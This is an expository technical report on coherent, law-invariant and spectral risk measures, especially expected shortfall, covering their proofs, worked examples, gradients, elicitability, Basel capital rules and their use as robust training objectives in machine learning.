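# Law-invariant coherent risk measures and their use as robust objectives in machine learning

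## Coherent risk measures and worst-case expectations

A risk measure assigns one number to an uncertain loss, such as its average or its largest possible value. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four axioms for measuring the risk of financial positions, and a risk measure that satisfies them is called coherent. Every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the loss, regardless of which event causes which loss. Minimising a law-invariant coherent risk measure instead of the average loss is one way to train a machine-learning model for data that differ from its training data.

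The study of risk measures began with the reserves that banks and insurers need against future losses. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, traces its spread over about 25 years into engineering design, operations, defence planning, statistics and machine learning. Risk measures are attractive partly because many of them allow for error in the probabilities, which are always an imperfect model of the uncertainty.

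In machine learning, a loss function ℓ(θ, z) penalises a model with parameters θ on an example z, for instance by the squared error of its prediction. Because the example is random, the loss is random too, and each choice of θ has its own distribution of losses. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard method, picks the θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, state the underlying assumption that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future examples. Under this assumption, a low average loss on the training examples is good evidence of a low average loss on future ones.

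Suppose a model's losses on ten equally likely examples are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a mean of 2. A second model that loses exactly 2 on every example has the same mean, so empirical risk minimisation ranks the two equally. If the first model's three hardest examples turn up twice as often in use as in training, each has probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the other seven share the remaining 0.4 equally. The first model's expected loss then rises to 3.0, while the second's stays at 2.

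The original probabilities form the reference distribution P, and the new ones form an alternative distribution Q. The density ratio w is Q's weight on an example divided by P's, which is 2 for the three hard examples and 4/7 for the other seven. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. It is called a subpopulation shift if the groups in the data stay the same and only their proportions change.

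A good average can conceal problems other than shifts. Holland and Tanabe also point to classifiers that have the lowest possible error rate but do very badly on a small class, and to decisions that are optimal on average but fail in rare catastrophic events. A model can also perform poorly for an under-represented group, which is hard to detect, let alone fix, when the dataset doesn't record who belongs to that group.

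### The four axioms

Let X and Y be two losses on the same examples, and let ρ be the risk measure. The axioms, in the loss form that Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, use, with subadditivity in place of their equivalent convexity condition, are these:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y on every example, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation by constants: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for every constant m.
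- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Much of the finance literature takes X to be a gain, which reverses some of the signs.

Monotonicity excludes the mean plus one standard deviation. A model with a loss of 6 on each of ten examples scores 6 on that measure. If its loss on one example drops to 0, the mean falls to 5.4 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.8. The score therefore rises to 7.2, even though the model does no worse on any example.

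The variance alone violates translation, since a model that loses 1,000 on every example has variance zero. The mean plus the variance violates positive homogeneity. The ten losses have mean 2 and variance 3.2, so they score 5.2, slightly worse than a constant loss of 5. If a change of units halves every loss, the scores become 1.8 and 2.5 and the ranking reverses.

In finance, subadditivity means that if each part of a portfolio carries little risk, the whole carries little too. In training, it is useful because, together with positive homogeneity, it makes ρ convex, meaning that the risk of a mixture of two losses is at most the same mixture of their risks. Suppose that ℓ(θ, z) is convex in θ for every example, as in linear or logistic regression. The loss at a point between θ and θ′ is then at most the corresponding mixture of the two losses. Since ρ is monotone and convex, the objective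 is also convex in θ, so any local minimum is a global one. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this benefit does not apply to them.

Value at risk, a quantile of the loss, is the best-known risk measure that fails subadditivity. At the 95% level, it is the smallest number x such that the loss is at most x with probability at least 95%. Consider two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. Each has a value at risk of 0, because it has a 96% chance of no loss. The chance that neither loses is only 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so the value at risk of the pair is 100, which is greater than the sum of the two individual values, 0.

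Cherny and Madan, in *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, repeat a harsher example from Artzner and colleagues. Each of 25 traders loses 100 if a bad event specific to that trader happens, and gains 1 otherwise. The 25 bad events have probability 1/25 each and never coincide, so exactly one of them always happens. Each trader's value at risk at the 95% level is −1, which looks excellent, but the firm as a whole is certain to lose 76.

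The problem in both cases is that a quantile depends on how probable a large loss is but not on how large it is. The 90% quantile of the ten losses is 4, and it would still be 4 if the largest loss were 600 instead of 6. Chouzenoux and colleagues list the quantile and the median among convex risk measures, which must satisfy monotonicity, translation and convexity but not necessarily positive homogeneity. This must be a mistake, because a portfolio holding half of each loan has a 95% quantile of 50, and convexity would require it to be at most 0.

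### The representation theorem

Number the examples 1 to N and write a loss X as the list of its values x₁, …, x_N. For weights q₁, …, q_N, let q·X stand for the weighted sum q₁x₁ + … + q_N x_N, which is the expected loss under q when the weights are probabilities. The theorem for finitely many examples is that ρ is coherent if and only if there is a non-empty, closed and convex set 𝒬 of probability distributions with

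ρ(X) = the maximum of q·X over all q in 𝒬.

The uncertainty set 𝒬 is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. It is closed if it contains its boundary, which ensures that some member attains the maximum.

One direction takes a few lines. Suppose ρ is such a maximum.

- If X ≤ Y on every example, then q·X ≤ q·Y for each q, because probabilities are non-negative, and the maxima stand in the same order.
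- Adding m to every loss adds m to q·X for each q, because probabilities sum to one.
- A factor λ ≥ 0 comes out of the sum and then out of the maximum.
- Let q be the worst distribution for X + Y. Then ρ(X + Y) = q·X + q·Y, and neither term can exceed the maximum for its own loss. The sum is therefore at most ρ(X) + ρ(Y), with equality only if a single distribution is the worst for both.

To prove the converse, we start from a measure ρ that satisfies the axioms and find the set. Let A be the acceptance set, which contains every loss X with ρ(X) ≤ 0. By translation, ρ(X) is the smallest constant we can subtract from X to bring it into A. For a bank, this is the capital that makes the position acceptable. By positive homogeneity, multiplying a member of A by a positive number gives another member, and by subadditivity, so does adding two members. A is therefore a convex cone. It is also closed,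 because by monotonicity and translation, changing a loss by at most ε in every outcome changes ρ by at most ε.

Let X be a loss and m a number just below ρ(X). The loss X − m has positive risk ρ(X) − m, so it lies outside A. Since A is a closed convex cone, some plane through the origin separates X − m from A. This means there are weights v, not all zero, with v·(X − m) > 0 and v·Z ≤ 0 for every Z in A. We have not yet shown that v is a probability distribution.

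Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative. Let Z be the loss that equals −1 on example i and 0 on all the others. Z never exceeds the zero loss, whose risk is 0 by positive homogeneity, so Z belongs to A by monotonicity. The inequality v·Z ≤ 0 then becomes −vᵢ ≤ 0, so vᵢ ≥ 0.

The plane determines v only up to a positive factor, so we can divide v by its total to get weights q that sum to one. For any loss Z, the shifted loss Z − ρ(Z) has risk 0 by translation, so it lies in A, which gives q·Z ≤ ρ(Z). The total must be one because ρ(1) = 1 and ρ(−1) = −1. A larger total would violate the inequality for the constant loss 1, and a smaller total would violate it for the constant loss −1.

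Let 𝒬 be the set of all probability distributions q with q·Z ≤ ρ(Z) for every loss Z. Then the maximum of q·X over 𝒬 cannot exceed ρ(X). For every m < ρ(X), the separation argument gives a q in 𝒬 with q·X > m, so the maximum is exactly ρ(X). Cherny's *Pricing with Coherent Risk* uses the same argument, in the general form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, to show that a closed convex set is the largest set that represents its measure. Different closed convex sets therefore give different measures.

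A larger set therefore makes the measure more cautious. As Cherny and Madan note, one measure is at least as high as another for every loss exactly when its largest set contains the other's. If the set contains only P, the measure equals 2, the average of the ten losses. If it contains every distribution on the ten examples, including the one that puts all its weight on the hardest, the measure equals 6, the largest loss. This worst case is often useless as an objective. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error, where the worst case over possible draws is infinite for every estimate and so can't be used to compare them.

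A convex risk measure, which need not be positively homogeneous, is the maximum over distributions q of q·X − c(q), where c is a convex penalty that can be positive for a distribution without excluding it. Coherent measures are the special case in which c is zero inside 𝒬 and infinite outside.

*Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2002) extends the theory to infinite spaces, which require an additional condition called the Fatou property. If a sequence of losses Xₙ stays within fixed bounds and converges in probability to X, then ρ(X) must be no higher than the lower limit of ρ(Xₙ). Without this condition, the separation step can yield weights that add up properly over finitely many events but not over infinitely many, and so are not probabilities. With it, ρ is again a worst-case expected loss, although the set may not contain a distribution that attains it. Every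 distribution in the set also gives zero probability to any event that has probability zero under P. A training set is finite, so the condition matters only for statements about the population it was drawn from.

### Law invariance

None of the four axioms involves P. Cherny and Madan stress that a coherent measure applies to a random variable, which assigns a loss to each example, and that two random variables with the same distribution can have different risks. A measure is law-invariant if it assigns the same risk to any two random variables with the same distribution.

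When examples are equally likely, two losses have the same distribution exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other, so law invariance means that shuffling the losses among the examples never changes ρ. This holds exactly when the uncertainty set 𝒬 is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a distribution q, it also contains every distribution that assigns the same ten weights in another order. Closure is sufficient because shuffling the losses with q fixed gives the same sum as shuffling q the opposite way with the losses fixed, so the maximum over 𝒬 does not change. To show that closure is also necessary, let q be in 𝒬 and let q′ be a shuffled copy. For any loss Z, q′·Z equals q·Z′ for some rearrangement Z′ of Z. This is at most ρ(Z′), which equals ρ(Z) by law invariance, so q′ meets the condition for membership of 𝒬.

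It follows that a law-invariant coherent measure of the ten losses is never below their mean. Averaging all permutations of any q in 𝒬 gives weight 1/10 to every example, and this average belongs to 𝒬 because 𝒬 is convex. The set therefore always contains the reference distribution, which is desirable for an objective meant to protect against departures from it. Without law invariance, the set can exclude the reference distribution. If 𝒬 contains only the distribution that spreads its weight over the five easiest examples, the measure of the ten losses is 0.6.

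Law invariance restricts a coherent risk measure only if different losses can have the same distribution. If there are just two examples, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, no two different losses do, so every coherent measure is law-invariant. Training sets usually weight their examples equally, so different losses can share a distribution and the property is a real restriction. Expected shortfall at α, the average of the worst fraction α of losses, is law-invariant. So are all mixtures of expected shortfalls at different α, and by Kusuoka's theorem every law-invariant coherent measure is the maximum over some set of such mixtures.

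Worst-group loss, the highest average loss among named groups, is coherent but not law-invariant. Suppose the ten examples belong to two groups of five, with losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 in the first and 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 in the second. The group averages are 0.6 and 3.4, so the worst-group loss is 3.4. If the same ten losses are instead split into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1, 1, 2, 6, both groups average 2 and the worst-group loss is 2. The uncertainty set of the worst-group loss consists of the mixtures of the two groups, in any proportion, with equal weights inside each group. Swapping the weights of one example from each group generally produces a weighting outside this set.

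Expected shortfall at one half is 3.4 in both cases. It is the average of the five largest losses, which is the highest average any group of five could have. Someone who knows the groups need only guard against changes in their proportions, while someone without labels, using a law-invariant measure, has to allow for the least favourable grouping.

Cherny and Madan argue against adding law invariance as a fifth axiom, because useful measures derived from a law-invariant one often lack it. Their example is the risk that a single factor, such as the oil price, brings to a portfolio. To measure it, one averages the loss at each value of the factor and then applies a coherent measure to the averages. Two portfolios with identical loss distributions can respond quite differently to the oil price, so the resulting measure need not be law-invariant. Worst-group loss has the same form, with the group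 label as the factor and the maximum as the coherent measure.

### From a risk measure to a training objective

To train with a coherent measure is to choose the θ that minimises ρ of the model's losses. By the representation theorem this is the same problem as

minimise over θ the maximum over q in 𝒬 of q₁ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + q_N ℓ(θ, z_N).

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over an uncertainty set 𝒬. Chouzenoux and colleagues explicitly link this to coherent risk measures to bring results from finance into machine learning, and recover empirical risk minimisation as the case where 𝒬 contains only the reference distribution. The worst q is chosen after θ and depends on it, so improving the model on the examples with the most weight may shift that weight to others.

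The value of the objective is an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in the uncertainty set. Suppose that training with expected shortfall at one half ends with the ten losses of the running example. The objective is then 3.4, so the expected loss is at most 3.4 under any distribution that gives no example a weight above 0.2. The shift described earlier, with weight 0.2 on each of the three hardest examples, is one of these distributions, and its expected loss of 3.0 is below the bound.

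Minimizing the worst-case expected loss over the set can increase the expected loss when the data do not shift or when they shift towards easier examples. Suppose a second model has a loss of 2.5 on every example. Its expected shortfall is 2.5, which is lower than the first model's, so this objective favours it even though its average loss is 0.5 higher. If the data in use then put weight 0.2 on each of the five easiest examples, a distribution that is also in the set, the second model has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 0.6 for the first.

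The bound does not apply to distributions outside the set. For example, a distribution that puts weight 0.3 on the loss of 6, 0.3 on the loss of 4 and 0.4 on the loss of 3 has an expected loss of 4.2. A larger set would include this distribution, but the bound would be higher and the model more cautious. No set of weights on the ten examples, however large, includes an eleventh example unlike any of them, and the model's loss on that example could be anything.

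## Expected shortfall, the average of the worst losses

Expected shortfall at α is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. It is also the highest expected loss over all distributions that give no example more than 1/α times its reference probability. These distributions form the uncertainty set, which grows as α falls. At α = 1 the set contains only the reference distribution P, and expected shortfall is the mean loss. As α falls towards 0, expected shortfall rises towards the largest possible loss.

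Expected shortfall is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), average value at risk, tail value at risk and superquantile. Royset uses "superquantile", which avoids financial terminology. Like many sources, Royset writes α for the confidence level, so a superquantile at α = 0.95 in Royset's notation is an expected shortfall at α = 0.05 in this report.

### Three equivalent definitions

Let Z be a random loss, and let F⁻¹(u) be its u-quantile, the smallest number x such that Z ≤ x with probability at least u. Write E for the expectation under P, and (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0. For α between 0 and 1, these three expressions are equal:

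1. the average of the upper quantiles, (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1;
2. the minimum over all thresholds η of η + E[(Z − η)₊]/α;
3. the maximum of E[wZ] over all density ratios w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

The minimum over thresholds is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000. Royset explains it with a firm that reserves η now to cover losses up to that amount, and counts each unit of loss beyond the reserve as 1/α units. A small reserve leaves the firm exposed to more of these excess losses, while a large one ties up money it will rarely need. Expected shortfall is the expected total cost at the η that minimizes it.

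If ten examples have losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, the tail at α = 0.2 contains exactly two of them, with losses 4 and 6, so the expected shortfall is 5. The density ratio is at most 5, so no example can have a probability above 0.5, and the worst distribution puts 0.5 on each of these two. In the threshold formula, η = 3 gives 3 + (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3)/0.2 = 5. Every other η between 3 and 4 also gives 5, but η = 2 and η = 5 both give 5.5.

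At α = 0.25 the tail contains the examples with losses 6 and 4 and half of the example with loss 3, so the expected shortfall is (6 + 4 + 1.5)/2.5 = 4.6. The highest possible probability is now 0.4, so the worst distribution puts 0.4 on each of the two hardest examples and the remaining 0.2 on the third. The only optimal threshold is 3, which gives 3 + 0.4/0.25 = 4.6.

It is easy to miscalculate expected shortfall by not splitting the third example. Averaging all losses of at least 3 gives 4.33, and averaging all losses above 3 gives 5. Royset notes that this sometimes causes confusion, and that both averages are correct when the loss has zero probability of equaling the quantile.

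To prove that the definitions agree, take any η and any permitted w. Since E[w] = 1,

E[wZ] = η + E[w(Z − η)] ≤ η + E[w(Z − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(Z − η)₊]/α.

The first inequality replaces negative values of Z − η with zero, and the second replaces w with its upper limit. The maximum over w therefore cannot exceed the minimum over η.

We still need an η and a w that make both inequalities equalities. Let t = F⁻¹(1 − α). By the definition of a quantile, P(Z > t) ≤ α ≤ P(Z ≥ t). Let η = t, and let w be 1/α where Z > t and 0 where Z < t. The examples with Z > t then have total weight P(Z > t)/α ≤ 1. We give any remaining weight to the examples with Z = t, where w can stay at or below 1/α because α ≤ P(Z ≥ t). Both equalities then hold, because w is 0 wherever Z − t is negative and 1/α wherever Z − t is positive.

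The same t gives the first expression, the average of the quantiles. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, F⁻¹(u) has the same distribution as Z, so E[(Z − t)₊] is the integral of (F⁻¹(u) − t)₊ from 0 to 1. F⁻¹(u) never decreases as u grows, so the integrand is F⁻¹(u) − t for u above 1 − α and zero below. Dividing the integral by α and adding t gives the average.

Expected shortfall is coherent because the third expression has the form given in the representation theorem. It is law-invariant because the first expression depends only on the quantiles of the loss.

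In particular, it passes the test that value at risk failed on the two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 4%. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes for a single loan are 4% at a loss of 100 and 1% at no loss, so its expected shortfall is 80. Both loans fail with probability 0.16%, and exactly one fails with probability 7.68%. The worst 5% of outcomes for the pair are therefore 0.16% at a loss of 200 and 4.84% at a loss of 100, which average 103.2, well below the 160 obtained by adding the expected shortfalls of the separate loans.

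### The worst subpopulation

The distributions with a density ratio of at most 1/α are exactly the possible subpopulations of mass α, as long as an example can belong to a subpopulation in part, like the example with loss 3 above. Suppose a group makes up a fraction α of the population, and let Q be the distribution of examples inside the group and Q′ the distribution outside it. Then P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′. Since Q′ has no negative probabilities, αQ can never exceed P, so the density ratio of Q is at most 1/α. Conversely, if the density ratio of Q is at most 1/α, then (P − αQ)/(1 − α) is a probability distribution and can serve as Q′. Expected shortfall is therefore the average loss of the worst such subpopulation.

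A group larger than α has a density ratio below 1/α, so it's in the set too. Expected shortfall at 0.2 is therefore an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. Choosing α means choosing the smallest group size to protect. The average loss of a smaller group can exceed the limit, as in the running example, where the hardest example is a tenth of the data and has a loss of 6.

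The limit can be far above the loss of any group that people care about. The worst fifth consists of whichever examples have the highest losses, and they may have nothing else in common. If the two examples with losses 2 and 3 came from the speakers of one language, that group's average loss would be 2.5, half the expected shortfall. Some of the highest-loss examples may also be mislabelled, which makes the measure sensitive to corrupted data.

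Royset describes the equivalence through two decision-makers who always reach the same number. One trusts the reference distribution but dislikes large losses, so averages the tail, while the other cares only about the expected loss but distrusts the probabilities, so guards against each being too low by a factor of up to 1/α.

### Gradients and ties

Gradient descent needs the gradient of the objective with respect to the model's parameters θ. In threshold form, the objective is the minimum over η of

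G(θ, η) = η + E[(ℓ(θ, z) − η)₊]/α.

If the loss has a continuous distribution, the derivative of G in η is 1 − P(ℓ(θ, z) > η)/α. This is zero at the optimal threshold, where exactly a fraction α of the losses lie above η. A small change in θ also moves the optimal threshold, but G is flat in η at that point, so the movement has no first-order effect. Only the direct effect of θ remains, and the gradient is

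E[∇ℓ(θ, z); ℓ(θ, z) > η]/α,

where the expectation counts only examples with a loss above η. This is the average gradient over the tail, and examples below the threshold contribute nothing.

A finite training set allows a more direct argument. If αN is a whole number k and the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest losses differ, a small change in θ leaves the same k examples with the largest losses. Near θ, the objective is therefore the average loss of those k examples, and its gradient is the average of their gradients. At α = 0.2, the gradient for the running example gives weight 0.5 to each of the two hardest examples. At α = 0.25, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as in the worst distribution. Empirical risk minimisation gives each of the ten examples a weight of 0.1.

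The objective may have no gradient when losses tie at the edge of the tail. At α = 0.4 the tail contains the losses 6, 4 and 3 and one of the two losses of 2. Suppose a small step in θ raises one of the two tied losses by ε, lowers the other by ε and leaves the rest unchanged. The higher one is now in the tail, so the objective rises by ε/4. The opposite step puts the other example in the tail and also raises the objective by ε/4. The objective therefore has a kink, like the absolute value at zero.

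If the two examples tie, splitting the last quarter of the weight between them in any way gives a worst distribution, and each split gives its own weighted average of gradients. If the losses are convex in θ, each of these averages is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the objective at θ and is nowhere above it. A program that sorts the losses picks one of these averages arbitrarily, which makes no difference if the tied examples have the same gradient.

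Ties often occur at the minimum, because training pushes the worst losses down until they meet others. Suppose we predict a single number θ for two examples with true values 0 and 10, under squared error and with α = 0.5. The objective is the larger of θ² and (θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 5, where both losses are 25 and their gradients are 10 and −10. A method that follows one gradient at a time with a fixed step size will keep jumping back and forth across the minimum, even though the average of the two gradients there is zero.

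### Optimising the threshold and the model together

If the loss is convex in θ, then G is jointly convex in θ and η. The difference ℓ(θ, z) − η is jointly convex because subtracting a linear term preserves convexity. The function (x)₊ is convex and never decreases, so applying it preserves convexity, as do averaging over examples and adding η. An algorithm can therefore adjust θ and η together, without sorting the losses or computing a quantile at each step. Royset adds that if the losses and any constraints are linear in θ, minimizing G over a finite dataset becomes a linear program with one extra variable per example.

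G is also an ordinary average over examples, so using it avoids the bias from computing expected shortfall separately on small batches. For neural networks, G is no longer jointly convex, but the formula still holds.

Minimising a quantile can lead to a very different choice from minimising expected shortfall. In an example from Royset, an investor divides money between two independent investments, each of which loses 2 per dollar with probability 0.1 and gains 1 per dollar otherwise. If x is the smaller of the two shares, the 90% quantile of the loss per dollar is 3x − 1. This is lowest when x = 0, so minimising the quantile puts everything into one investment. Expected shortfall at α = 0.1 is 2 − 2.7x, which falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0.65 at x = 0.5, so minimising it splits the money evenly.

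### Bank capital rules

Banks must hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of national supervisors, sets the international standards, which for many years used value at risk at the 99% level. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed moving to expected shortfall. A second version, published in 2013, settled on the 97.5% level, or α = 0.025.

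The main reason was that value at risk does not measure losses beyond the quantile, and the old rules gave banks an incentive to take on the risk of such losses. For example, a trade that loses 1,000 with probability 0.5% and nothing otherwise has a value at risk of 0 at 99% but an expected shortfall of 200 at 97.5%.

The Basel Committee believed expected shortfall at 97.5% would capture broadly as much risk as value at risk at 99%, with more stable results and often less sensitivity to extreme outliers. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

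Royset reports a theorem that further supports the choice. Up to scale, expected shortfall is the only monotone, law-invariant measure that satisfies a continuity condition and gives "no reward for concentration". This last property means that if all positions suffer their largest losses in the same stress event, the portfolio's risk equals the sum of their separate risks.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the most severe 12-month period of stress for their portfolio, which changes the reference distribution whose tail is averaged. Banks that use internal models must still measure default risk by value at risk, at 99.9% over one year.

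The standard has been slow to become law. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the Basel Committee completed it in January 2019, and its members eventually agreed to apply it from January 2023. Canada and Japan were applying it by mid-2024, but the EU postponed it twice, to 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the Commission added temporary relief until the end of 2029, including an optional multiplier that offsets increases in banks' capital requirements. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the relief will take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects.

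The Commission expects the UK to apply the standardised approach, which uses prescribed formulas, from 2027 and internal models from 2028. US regulators made a new proposal in March 2026 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). The final rule was still pending at the end of July, when ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, used its *US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026) to ask for changes.

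Banks calculate expected shortfall themselves only if they use internal models, and few in Europe may choose to. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the June relief had done little to encourage them. The EU rules may also change again. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in December that the Commission was likely to drop a rebate for the standardised approach.

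### Elicitability and the comparison of models

The usual way to judge which of two methods forecasts expected shortfall more accurately is to score each forecast against what happened and compare the average scores. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, calls a property of a distribution elicitable if there is a scoring rule whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true value of that property. The mean is elicitable, because squared error is such a rule. Value at risk is also elicitable, but expected shortfall is not, a result that Brehmer credits to Gneiting.

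To see why, suppose a suitable scoring rule existed and two loss distributions had the same expected shortfall e. The forecast e would have the lowest expected score under both distributions. A forecast's expected score under an equal mixture of the distributions is the average of its expected scores under each, so e would also have the lowest expected score under the mixture. The mixture would therefore have expected shortfall e.

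Mixing two loss distributions that have the same expected shortfall can produce a distribution with a different one. At α = 0.5, expected shortfall is the average of the worst half of losses. A constant loss of 1 has expected shortfall 1, and so does a loss that is 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Their equal mixture is 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8, so its expected shortfall is 1.25.

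Fissler and Ziegel proved, as Brehmer recounts, that expected shortfall is elicitable jointly with value at risk. The forecaster then submits two numbers, a threshold η and an expected shortfall e. For losses with a positive expected shortfall, one suitable score is

log e + (η + (z − η)₊/α)/e,

where z is the loss that occurs. The expected score is log e + G(η)/e, where G(η) is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression. For a given η, this is lowest at e = G(η), where it equals log G(η) + 1. The best η is therefore the one that minimises G. That is the value at risk, if the quantile is unique, and the minimum of G is the expected shortfall.

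We can still compare trained models by expected shortfall on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. We compute it directly from each model's losses on these examples, and since no forecast is involved, we don't need a scoring rule. With enough examples, the result approaches the expected shortfall in the population. But at α = 0.05, a held-out set of 1,000 examples has only 50 in the tail, so the comparison is usually noisier than one of average losses.

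As in the mixture example, two held-out sets of equal size can each have an expected shortfall of 1 but a combined expected shortfall of 1.25. Averaging the results from separate sets can therefore give the wrong value, so we should pool the losses first. Alternatively, we can fix η using other data and average η + (z − η)₊/α over the held-out examples. The expected value of this average is never below the true expected shortfall, and the usual standard errors for averages apply to it.

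Elicitability matters directly when a model forecasts expected shortfall, such as the average of the worst 5% of tomorrow's possible losses given today's prices. No loss function that scores this forecast alone can be used to reliably rank two models or train one. If the model also predicts the quantile, the joint score can be used for both.

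## Spectral risk measures and Kusuoka's theorem

Expected shortfall gives the same weight to every loss in the tail and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure can use any weights that never decrease as the loss grows. For N equally likely examples, numbered so that x₁ ≤ … ≤ x_N, its value is

a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N, where 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ … ≤ a_N and the weights sum to one.

Equal weights of 1/N give the mean, weights of 1/k on the k largest losses give expected shortfall at k/N, and a weight of 1 on the largest loss gives the maximum. For a general random loss, the weights become a non-decreasing function φ that integrates to one over the interval from 0 to 1. The risk measure is then the integral of φ(u)F⁻¹(u) over that interval, where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the loss.

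Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proposed spectral risk measures partly for investors who care about more than the tail. The running example has losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and its expected shortfall at 0.2 is 5. It would still be 5 if the eight smallest losses were all zero. Half the mean plus half the expected shortfall at 0.2 is 3.5 for the original losses and 3.0 for the modified ones. This measure puts weight 0.30 on each of the two largest losses and 0.05 on each of the others, so every example contributes to the gradient in training, while expected shortfall at 0.2 uses only two of the ten.

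Acerbi proved that a weighted average of sorted losses is coherent exactly when the weights are non-negative, never decrease with the loss and sum to one. If a smaller loss had more weight than a larger one, the measure would violate subadditivity. For instance, in a dataset of two examples, suppose the smaller loss has weight 0.6 and the larger has weight 0.4. The losses (0, 2) and (1, 0) then score 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, but their sum (1, 2) scores 1.4. Value at risk is not subadditive for the same reason, since it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the larger losses above it.

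### The mixture formula

Every spectral measure on N equally likely examples is a mixture of expected shortfalls at the levels 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. With a₀ = 0, the weight on the expected shortfall at k/N is

μ_k = k(a_{N−k+1} − a_{N−k}).

These weights are non-negative because the aᵢ never decrease. The mixture is correct if it gives each loss xᵢ a total weight of aᵢ. The expected shortfall at k/N gives weight 1/k to each of the k largest losses, so multiplying it by μ_k gives each of them a_{N−k+1} − a_{N−k}. The loss xᵢ is among the k largest when N − k + 1 ≤ i, so its total weight is (a₁ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁) + … + (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁), which is aᵢ. The μ_k sum to one because the aᵢ do and each expected shortfall distributes a total weight of one.

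For the weights 0.05 and 0.30, the sorted list rises only twice. The rise from 0 to 0.05 at the smallest loss gives μ₁₀ = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the rise from 0.05 to 0.30 at the ninth-smallest gives μ₂ = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. We recover half the mean plus half the expected shortfall at 0.2, which equals 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5.

On ten points, expected shortfall at 0.25 includes only half of the third-largest loss, but it is still a mixture of expected shortfalls at 0.2 and 0.3. Its weights on the three largest losses, from the largest down, are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the mixture puts weight μ₂ = 0.4 on expected shortfall at 0.2 and μ₃ = 0.6 on expected shortfall at 0.3. These expected shortfalls are 5 and 13/3, so the mixture equals 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 13/3 = 4.6, as before.

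### Distortion measures and losses that rise and fall together

Insurers arrived at the same measures by changing probabilities. The mean of a non-negative loss X is the integral of P(X > y) over levels y ≥ 0. A distortion measure replaces this with the integral of g(P(X > y)), where g never decreases, g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(t) > t, the distortion raises the probability used for exceeding each level. Acerbi notes that a 1995 insurance paper contains a very similar theorem, published before the axioms of coherence appeared in finance.

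For equally likely examples, g(k/N) is the total weight on the k largest losses. The weights never decrease with the loss exactly when g is concave on these points, and Pichler (2018), in *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization*, treats the spectral and distortion forms as essentially the same concept. For half the mean plus half the expected shortfall at 0.2, g(t) is 0.5t plus the smaller of 2.5t and 0.5. On the running example it gives these values:

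| Level y | P(X > y) | g(P(X > y)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

If we multiply each row by the width of its band and add, the middle column gives the mean, 2, and the last column gives 3.5.

Spectral measures are also the law-invariant coherent measures that are additive for comonotone losses. Two losses X and Y are comonotone if, whenever X is higher on example i than on example j, Y is at least as high on i as on j. We can then put the examples in an order that sorts X, Y and X + Y from lowest to highest. A spectral measure ρ therefore gives each example the same weight in all three, so ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

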